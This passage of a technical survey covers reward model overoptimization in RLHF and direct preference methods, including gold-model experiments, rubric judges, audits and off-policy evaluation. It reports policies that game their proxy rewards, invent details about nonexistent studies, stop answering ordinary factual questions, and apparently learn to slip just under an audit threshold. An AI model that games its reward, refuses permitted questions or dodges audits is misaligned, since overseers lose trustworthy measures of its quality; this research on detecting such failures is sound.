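Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment for four rounds, repeating most settings with eight random seeds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy and optimized a policy against it. The proxies differed from round to round, so only the gold model scored all the policies on the same scale.

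The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank over the rounds, but the improvement leveled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained after four. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence.

Training the proxy on the preference data from every round worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round proxy, which had the same amount of data, so labels on the current policy's answers help even without more data.

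The best results came from restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it failed to recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula for k rounds assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, the procedure that did badly here. Wolf and colleagues used much smaller models, so their result doesn't refute the formula, but it shows how much the formula depends on a and b staying constant.

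Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the two diverged again late in every round, even when the averages looked close.

### How much data supports how much optimization

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one that covers both data and KL. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

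Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It assumes that a fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt, and that the reference policy chooses among the suitable ones independently of their rewards.

For any positive t, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K nats can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit explains why the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL.

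The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy knows nothing about the rest. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is, on average, no more than σ√( 2 log(1 + 2pM) ) above the mean. Both limits apply, so

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

Suppose σ = 1 and one response in a thousand suits a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 5.3 and the largest possible gain is 3.26. With 200,000 comparisons, these rise to 6.0 and 3.46. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 6% and justifies an extra 0.7 nats of KL.

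When K exceeds the limit set by the data, the bound flattens out but measured gold scores fall. They fall because real proxies lead the policy to responses whose high proxy scores the data don't support. An ideal proxy would avoid those responses, and the bound describes the best possible use of the data.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

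The data clearly rule out fast growth but distinguish less well between slow-growing curves. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels. Tests with the larger proxies and noise-free labels did favor the square root. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the law describes the benefit of covering more prompts, not of collecting more labels for the same ones. They selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training policies, and leave a test with real training to future work.

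### Stronger judges as gold models

In the original design, the gold model supplies the labels that the proxy learns from. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement for rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the final policies, so a poor result couldn't come from a mismatch between the rubric writer and the judge.

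They also showed mathematically that proxy errors do the most harm among the top responses. Under the KL-penalized objective, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). Suppose the proxy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then gives 63% of its probability to the top tenth of responses and less than 1% to the bottom half, so errors among the worst responses hardly matter, even though the policy's KL divergence is only about 1.3 nats. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs gives errors among the best and worst responses similar weight, which may be one reason it predicts training outcomes so poorly.

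Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refine its rubrics by looking for differences between answers that were already excellent. On health questions, policies trained with the refined rubrics beat a fixed rival 34.4% of the time, up from 21.7% with the original ones. Their scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The HealthBench result is useful because the gold model didn't write the benchmark.

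*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changed the design by using a training judge, GPT-4o mini, that didn't learn from the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. The two judges disagreed from the start, so the size of the gap between their scores partly reflects different grading preferences. The researchers look only at whether the scores move apart.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on medical questions, and every 20 steps the training judge and the gold judge graded its answers to 1,000 separate HealthBench prompts. The two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

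Yang, Guo and colleagues argue correctly that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make it bend. They acknowledge that a bias that depends on the text could. Late in training, the policy filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists. If Claude penalized those more than a doctor would, the measured decline would be too steep. Some decline is probably real, though, because the headers and lists added little content.

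The proposed remedy is to ignore a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. With half the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The highest score during training changed much less. A team that already uses a gold judge could stop the ordinary science run at its peak of 67.5%, which is higher than the 57.4% that the run with dropped criteria averaged over those later steps.

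Almost all of these results come from single training runs, and scores varied considerably between runs in the one setting that was repeated. For the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, dropout raised the gold score from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, but the score with dropout was 23.1% in another.

### Auditing with a gold model during training

A gold model that is too expensive to score every training response could still check a few of them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tests this idea after measuring how much of a policy's gain is genuine. To measure this, it averages the scores of two 8-billion-parameter gold models, divides the gain in that average by the gain in the proxy score, and subtracts the result from one. If the proxy score rises by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.59, 41% of the proxy gain is unsupported by the gold scores. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning,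 the unsupported share ranged from 41% to 66%, depending on the policy and the proxy. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty.

Policies with similar curves can behave very differently. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against an equally accurate Llama-based proxy invented far less, but they also stopped answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

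In the audits, the gold models scored each response with probability p. An audited response received its gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much. The researchers kept p times the penalty constant and compared frequent audits with small penalties to rare audits with large ones. AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 71.4% of the time with audits of 20% of responses, 67.2% with audits of 2%, and 66.6% with no audits.

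The study didn't use the gold score as its main outcome because the policies had by then trained on it. The results support that choice. Rare severe audits cut the unsupported share of the proxy gain from 41% to 20% when measured by the gold models, but hardly at all when measured by the other judges. Relying on the gold models alone would have made these audits look very effective.

A policy may learn to avoid audits that follow a predictable rule. In one condition, the gold models checked responses on which two proxies disagreed by more than a set amount. About 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below that threshold. This may be a sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the confidence interval for the comparison with random audits just includes zero.

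### From gold models to people

Researchers use gold models for two purposes. In the experiments on scaling laws, ensembles and repeated rounds, the gold model represents any source of preferences that a proxy imitates imperfectly. Its preferences should be about as hard to imitate as people's, but they don't need to be good. In the rubric and audit experiments, researchers use the gold model to decide whether real answers improved, so its scores have to reflect quality accurately.

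Gao and colleagues asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one a small proxy reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the one it scored highest described a pothole that damages passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The pothole answer's higher gold score does no harm in a study of how proxies fail to match a gold model, because the gold model defines the right answer, but it would be wrong as a measure of whether the policy had become better at riddles.

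Even for the scaling laws, gold models are probably not as hard to imitate as people. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real labels. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment has the same weakness. If a proxy can copy a related model more easily than it can copy people, the experiments will understate how quickly overoptimization sets in.

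A second problem appears when the gold model has itself learned from people. The proxy's error relative to people then has two parts:

proxy − people = (proxy − gold) + (gold − people)

The experiment measures only the first bracket. Suppose the gold model overrates answers with bulleted lists by 0.5, and the proxy learns this bias from the gold model's labels. If training raises the share of answers with lists from 10% to 80%, the average gold score rises by 0.35 with no matching rise in human ratings. The gold curve would then peak later and higher than a human curve.

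Human labels can also be wrong, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They regard this gap between labels and intentions as the main limitation of their work, because they can't detect it with a design that begins with the labels.

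The basic pattern also holds with human judges. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), published two years before the gold-model experiments, trained policies against a reward model with a range of KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. On ordinary summaries, the paper's largest reward model agreed with labelers almost as often as they agreed with one another, about 67% of the time, although the overoptimization test used an earlier version. Evidently, a reward model that agrees well with people on ordinary text may still be unsuitable as gold for heavily optimized text.

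*AlpacaFarm* (2023) comes closest to directly comparing human and synthetic judges. It trained policies on human preferences and had people evaluate them, then repeated the experiment with simulated annotators. With both, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies earned more reward. The win rate did not fall with simple GPT-4 preferences, which lack the variability of human annotators. An experiment with a synthetic judge can therefore fail to show overoptimization, depending on how researchers build the judge. Noise can't be the only cause of overoptimization, though, because Gao and colleagues still saw it with noise-free labels.

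*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its automated reference judge with two of the researchers, who used the same rubrics to grade responses from 24 training checkpoints. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close enough to confirm a large decline but not to rank two similar checkpoints. Because the researchers used the judge's rubrics, the comparison can't show whether the rubrics themselves are any good.

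*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) took 1,600 summaries that people had already rated and gave more weight to those that a reward model or an AI judge scored highly. It then tried to predict how much the average human rating would rise. Adding a second-order term, which lets the predicted curve bend, reduced the error by about a quarter for both scorers. This is modest evidence from human ratings that the curve bends, as it does in the gold-model formulas. But the experiment tested only a small shift toward high-scoring summaries, far smaller than the shifts at which gold scores collapse.

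These human results support the rise and fall but not the particular formulas, the gains from ensembles and repeated rounds, or the √(log M) law, all of which rest on gold models' scores. Aouad and colleagues name a test with human preferences as a next step. Researchers could run one without reproducing a whole curve, by asking people whether they prefer answers from the policy at the gold model's peak or from one well past it. If people chose the peak policy's answers 57% of the time, 1,000 judgments would be enough to distinguish that from chance (z ≈ 4.4), and would take about 17 hours at a minute each.

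## Measuring overoptimization when no reward model was trained

A gold-model experiment plots a proxy score and a gold score, and the gap between them shows how far the policy has exploited the proxy. DPO doesn't use a proxy reward model, so only the gold score can be plotted. The policy can still get worse as training goes on.

A policy's average implicit reward on its own responses always equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Plotted against KL, it is a straight line whether the responses are improving or becoming nonsense, so it can't replace the proxy score for measuring overoptimization.

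*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a version of the gold curve but drops the proxy curve.

| | Gao and colleagues' gold-model design | Rafailov and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of optimization | KL divergence from the starting policy | The same |
| True quality | Gold model's average score | GPT-4's win rate against the dataset's summaries |
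| Source of the training labels | The gold model | People |
| Learned objective | Proxy's average score | No counterpart |
| Gap between objective and truth | Proxy score minus gold score | No counterpart |
| Size of the learned reward | Proxy size, separate from policy size | Policy size |

The most serious loss is the gap between the proxy and gold scores. When the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, researchers know that the policy did what the proxy rewarded and that the proxy was wrong. When a DPO policy's win rate falls, the cause could be the preferences it learned, responses that the preference data never covered, or the judge. GPT-4, the judge, didn't label the training pairs, so part of any fall could come from differences between its judgments and the labelers'.

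A win rate also flattens out near its limits, so it barely registers changes in a policy that already wins most of its comparisons.

### The same hump with three different losses

Rafailov and colleagues tested three direct alignment algorithms. If Δ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, their losses on a pair are

DPO: −log σ(Δ)

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO): (Δ − 1)²

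Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC): max(0, 1 − Δ)

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while SLiC's reaches zero at a gap of 1 and stays there. IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises as the gap widens further. At a gap of 5, the losses are 0.007 for DPO, 0 for SLiC and 16 for IPO.

The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model with supervised learning, then trained it for one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs. They used seven values of β for each method and size, for a total of 63 combinations. They evaluated the final policy and four intermediate checkpoints from each run on 256 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo comparing two summaries shown in random order.

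All three methods produced hump-shaped curves, in which the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. Most policies with a small β, and therefore a wide KL budget, did best after only a quarter of the training data. After that, their win rates dropped while their KL kept growing. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so one run isn't enough to locate the peak precisely. The evidence for the hump is that it recurs across methods, model sizes and values of β. It also appeared when DPO and SLiC were used to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

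IPO was less prone to overoptimization and generally ended with a lower KL for the same β, as expected from a loss that penalizes wide gaps. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO policies showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest models did worst, reaching much higher KL values and declining almost immediately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policy size barely affected where the gold score peaked, while larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. A plausible explanation is that a small DPO policy is also a small reward model, so it has the weaknesses of a small proxy.

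Rafailov and colleagues regressed each checkpoint's implicit reward for its own summaries on their length in tokens. Length explained much more of the variance in reward for the 1-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under wide ones. Correcting for length during training changed how win rate varied with KL, but it didn't remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

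### How well the old scaling law fits

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, R = d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL, using the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. They found this somewhat surprising, since the formula came from experiments with a separate reward model.

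But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, and Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d), is a quadratic in d. The measurements therefore don't show which of the two laws direct methods follow.

Suppose the true curve is the reinforcement-learning formula with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, scaled so that the win rate gains 20 points at its peak, near d = 7.4. Between d = 3 and d = 11, a quadratic with the same peak stays within 3 points of this curve, less than the standard error of one measurement. The data therefore support little beyond what both formulas describe, a gain that shrinks and reverses.

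### Choosing a checkpoint

Ideally, a developer would stop training when win rate peaks, using numbers that training already produces. Rafailov and colleagues tested two such numbers: the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning how often it scores the preferred response in a pair higher, and the value of the training objective. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate. For IPO the relationship was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and it vanished among models of the same size. The value of the training objective predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

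The checkpoint with the lowest loss won't necessarily write the best summaries. The loss measures how well the policy ranks two texts that someone else wrote, while the win rate depends on what the policy writes itself.

Newer and larger models behave the same way. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, ran DPO on four base models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs, then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not pick the best checkpoint.

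The loss can also get worse while accuracy improves. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares held-out loss with accuracy on four agent benchmarks. In three fine-tuning runs the loss was lowest near step 600, but two of the three models were most accurate at step 1,396, the last checkpoint. For its DPO runs, the paper uses accuracy on a development set instead of loss to choose checkpoints.

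Some researchers still use the margin, which is the average gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) selects the DPO checkpoint with the largest margin, reasoning that preference discrimination peaks there. The evidence against this rule is fairly strong. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, then compared their answers to 433 prompts with those of rival models. Neither a higher likelihood for the preferred responses nor a wider likelihood gap reliably improved the win probability. For DPO and IPO, very wide gaps were associated with worse performance after about 1,000 steps.

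Shi and colleagues computed win probabilities with a fixed reward model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time. They subtracted the rival's score from their policy's score and applied the logistic function to the difference.

Shi and colleagues also proposed two warning signs that need no judge, both computed from the policy's ten most likely next tokens. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy of these ten probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which meant that the policy was choosing unlikely tokens more often. Monitoring these numbers takes almost no extra compute, but the useful signal depends on the loss, and they identified the turning points in runs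 whose win probabilities they already had.

A third proposal is to watch the implicit reward of the preferred responses alone. Across 16 DPO configurations for tool-using agents, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) found that whether this reward stayed positive was more informative than margin or accuracy. In one configuration that overfitted, the score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues found that in summarization the implicit reward of preferred responses fell below zero while the win rate was still improving, and the win rate declined only after the reward had fallen a long way. The findings may differ because a post has many good summaries, so a policy can drop one and write another, whereas a correct tool call has few substitutes.

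The best KL at which to stop training varies from model to model, even though the hump is a function of KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse.

The dependable method is to generate responses at several points in training, starting well before the end of the first epoch, and evaluate them with a judge other than the policy.

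### Why the data leave so many optimal policies

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of constraints. A direct method's loss depends only on differences between the implicit rewards of responses that appear together in a pair, so any change to the policy that preserves those differences leaves the loss unchanged. The preference data can be written as a matrix with one row for each pair and one column for every possible response to every prompt. Each row has +1 in the preferred response's column, −1 in the rejected one's and 0 elsewhere. Because the matrix has far more columns than rows, it is rank-deficient, meaning that many different sets of implicit rewards produce identical differences.

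Their example has one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons, one in which y₁ beat y₂ and one in which y₂ beat y₁. Nobody ever compared y₃ with anything. If Δ is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, the DPO loss is

−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)

which is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that also does so reaches the minimum. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), which splits its answers between the two responses people have seen, is optimal. So is (0, 0, 1), which always gives the response nobody has seen. Strictly, the second is a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) has exactly the same loss as a policy that gives y₁ and y₂ half the probability each.

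Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy assigns probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) to the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, where y₃ is gibberish. Under the policy (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the implicit reward of the gibberish is log(0.98/0.10) ≈ 2.28 and that of each sensible response is log(0.01/0.45) ≈ −3.81. The gibberish has a much higher implicit reward, although no preference in the data supports this.

The loss has a finite minimum in this example because the labels conflict, but training on any pair leaves the policy free to shift probability to answers outside that pair. Policy D in the earlier three-answer example is an extreme case, with nearly all its probability on an answer outside the comparison.

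An explicit reward model trained on the same two comparisons would have no more information about y₃. But reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and penalizes its KL divergence from the reference, so drifting toward y₃ would lower the policy's objective unless the reward model happened to rate y₃ highly. DPO's loss, by contrast, contains no term for y₃.

To check that the problem isn't limited to large language models, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with three choices at each of three steps. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs produced different distributions.

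Barla and colleagues express the same idea in terms of coverage. For one prompt, a policy's coverage coefficient is the sum over responses of π(y)²/π_data(y), where π_data is the policy that generated the training responses. If π_data is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the coefficient is 1 for the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and infinite for any policy that gives y₃ a nonzero probability. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coefficient among all policies, so they are of little use when even one policy can produce a response that π_data never produces.

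As a remedy, Barla and colleagues train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data. They then favor responses that all the policies consider reasonably probable, using roughly the lowest of the policies' estimates for each response. With two or three policies, win rates rose and then leveled off instead of dropping. Their proof covers only small problems in which prompts and responses can be listed in a table.

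### Bringing back a gold model

Experiments that restored the gold model show that missing coverage can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used four public preference datasets, with data on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the training pairs. In offline training, policies learned directly from those pairs. In online training, a separate proxy preference model with 770 million parameters, fitted beforehand to the same pairs, judged fresh responses from the policy throughout training. Most policies also had 770 million parameters, and both kinds of training used the IPO loss, so the main difference was where the responses came from.

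The gold model judged each checkpoint against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. Because the gold model also supplied the labels, a decline can't come from a mismatch between the labelers' preferences and the judge's, as it could in Rafailov and colleagues' study.

Win rates rose and then fell with KL for both online and offline training. Online training had higher win rates at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest advantage on summarization and helpfulness. The researchers tuned the offline runs over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths but used one fixed configuration for the online runs, so uneven tuning doesn't explain online training's advantage.

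They then saved every response and label from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When the data was shuffled, the new policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, except on the Arena votes. Both orders contained the same responses, so the difference came from whether the responses resembled the policy's own at the time it learned from them.

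Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a reason. Near the reference policy, part of the direct loss acts like a KL penalty, but only while the training responses resemble what the current policy would write. In a four-action example with a small β, the gradient of this part could even point away from the gradient of the real KL penalty. To fix this, they multiply each pair's loss by essentially the same weight that Ackermann and colleagues used to refit reward models, with a cap on extreme values.

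In the experiments, a gold reward model labeled Reddit summaries and scored a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. With weak regularization, the performance of DPO and most of its rivals peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. The weighted version's KL stopped growing at about 30 nats, and its performance did not decline. As the policy drifted, the old responses became unlikely under it, so their weights shrank and learning faded. This works much like early stopping but needs no evaluation set.

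Tang and colleagues also found that a policy's implicit reward was a poor guide to the quality of its responses. Offline policies ranked the preference pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies did so slightly less than half the time but wrote better responses. Comparing these policies by implicit-reward accuracy would therefore have favored the wrong training method. None of the policies could rank its own samples significantly better than chance.

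With gold labels and a gold judge, researchers can establish that a direct method overoptimizes, at what KL its score peaks, and which of two methods scores higher at the same KL. They can't tell whether human ratings would peak at the same KL. The offline runs also still have no proxy curve, because the policy was trained directly on the data, without a separate reward model.

### An explicit model trained on the same pairs

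Researchers could draw a substitute for that curve by training an explicit reward model on the preference pairs that DPO used, freezing it, and scoring every checkpoint with it. The scores would bear on a dispute about whether the decline is ordinary overfitting. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats it as overfitting to the training set, unlike the problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy explores and finds responses that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues agree that the causes may differ but think that more than ordinary overfitting is involved.

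If the explicit reward model's score keeps rising while the policy's win rate under an outside judge falls, the preferences, or what a model can learn from them, favor something the judge dislikes. Reinforcement learning on the same data would probably have had the same problem. If both fall, the DPO policy is producing text that scores poorly even under a reward learned from its own training data, which suggests that the unconstrained loss is the cause.

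The explicit model in this test may itself be unreliable on the text that a drifting policy writes. Tang and colleagues' proxy preference model ranked responses from an online run more accurately than the policies did, but its accuracy fell as the run progressed. The explicit model's score also wouldn't be a proxy score in Gao and colleagues' sense, because the DPO policy never optimized against that model. A gap between the score and the judge's win rate therefore wouldn't measure exploitation.

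Outside judges can disagree sharply about direct methods too. Nguyen and colleagues compared five methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, computing win rates against the preferred responses with both GPT-4 and a reward model trained on preference data. The weighted version of DPO ranked first under both. A version of DPO with a length penalty ranked second under the reward model, at 83.9%, but last under GPT-4, at 58.0%. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may explain some of this difference, but no gold model had labeled these pairs, so the experiment can't show which ranking is right.

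## Estimating a policy's quality from logged data

Every comparison so far has needed new responses from the policies and something to score them. But a company may have ratings only for an older policy's responses, such as a year of chats in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new policy's quality from data that a different policy produced. This is difficult because the log has no ratings for responses the old policy didn't give. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the example of internet advertising, where a log records whether a user clicked on the ad that appeared but not whether they would have clicked on another one.

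### Three estimators

The logging policy, π₀, produced the log, and the target policy, π, is the policy being evaluated. Each record contains a prompt x, the logging policy's response y and a rating r.

Importance weighting reweights the logged ratings so that they stand in for the target policy's:

V = average over log records of [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] · r

Importance sampling counts a logged response double if the target policy is twice as likely to give it as the logging policy was. It doesn't need a reward model, but it needs both policies' probabilities for each logged response.

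The direct method uses a learned reward r̂ instead of the logging policy's probabilities:

V = average over prompts x of [ average over responses y sampled from π(·|x) of r̂(x, y) ]

This is the same calculation as scoring a policy with a fixed reward model.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct it:

V = direct method + average over log records of [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] · ( r − r̂(x, y) )

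The correction is importance weighting applied to the reward model's errors instead of to the ratings.

Suppose one prompt has two possible responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Target policy's probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| True mean rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Importance weight | 0.375 | 3.5 |

The target policy's true value is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78. With an unlimited log, importance weighting gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.9 = 0.78, which is correct. The direct method gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, because the learned reward for the second response is 0.6 instead of 0.9. The average rating in the log is 0.58, so a team that compared it with 0.57 would keep the old policy, although the new one is better by 0.20. The reward model's error is 0 on the first response and 0.3 on the second,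 so the doubly robust correction is 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.3 = 0.21. Adding this to 0.57 gives 0.78.

With 1,000 logged records of this prompt and ratings of 0 or 1, the standard error is about 0.041 for importance weighting and 0.021 for the doubly robust estimator. A thousand fresh ratings of the target policy's own responses would give 0.013. The log therefore gives about the same precision as 100 fresh ratings with importance weighting and roughly 400 with the doubly robust estimator, even though the reward model that the doubly robust estimator uses is wrong about one of the two responses.

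The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are right. If the company didn't record the probabilities and guesses 0.5 for each response, the weights become 0.6 and 1.4, and importance weighting gives 0.49. The doubly robust estimate is 0.57 + 0.2 × 1.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.65, which is closer to the true value of 0.78 than importance weighting or the reward model's 0.57. With a perfect reward model, the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.78. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average of the product of the two errors. In this example, the reward error on the second response is −0.3, the relative error in its logging probability is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, and the target policy gives that response 70% of the time, so the bias is −0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.126.

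They tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into logs by revealing the result for one randomly chosen label per example. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, as expected when the probabilities of choosing each label are known, and the doubly robust estimator was the less noisy of the two. The direct method had a much larger bias because a simple linear model couldn't capture the errors it had to predict.

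### Why the weights explode over long text

Those datasets had at most 26 possible actions. A language model's response can be hundreds of tokens long, and small differences between the two policies' token probabilities multiply. If the target policy gives each token of a 500-token response a probability 2% higher than the logging policy does, the importance weight is 1.02^500 ≈ 20,000. If each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

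The weights average 1 over the logging policy's possible responses, so if most are tiny, a few must be very large. Suppose the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution and the target policy is 10 nats of KL divergence from the logging policy, a modest distance for reinforcement learning. The typical weight is then e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005, while the average squared weight is e^20, or about 485 million. It would therefore take roughly that many logged responses to learn as much about the target policy's quality as from rating one fresh response from it.

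A log of ordinary size will probably contain none of the rare responses with huge weights. The importance-weighted estimate is then close to 0, whatever the ratings are. The doubly robust correction also shrinks to almost nothing, so the direct method's bias remains. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove a version of this result in *OTROPE* and note that companies often can't compute the weights anyway, because the probabilities of many commercial models aren't available.

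### What the explicit reward contributes

An explicit reward model can score responses that are not in the log. Suppose the logging policy in the example had always given the first response. Importance weighting would return 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which counts the second response as having a reward of zero. The direct and doubly robust estimates would both be 0.57, and both would rely entirely on the learned reward for the second response. With long text, nearly every response from the target policy is missing from the log.

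A developer who has only a DPO policy might plug in its implicit reward as r̂. In the example, let the logging policy also be the reference and set β = 1, so that each implicit reward is the logarithm of an importance weight. The two rewards are then log 0.375 ≈ −0.981 and log 3.5 ≈ 1.253, and the direct method gives

0.3 × (−0.981) + 0.7 × 1.253 ≈ 0.583

This is the policy's KL divergence from its reference, as it is for any policy scored with its own implicit reward. The calculation doesn't use the ratings. If users had rated the second response 0.1 on average, the target policy's true value would be 0.22, but the estimate would still be 0.583. The estimate therefore gives the developer no evidence that the policy moved in the right direction, because the formula assumes that it did.

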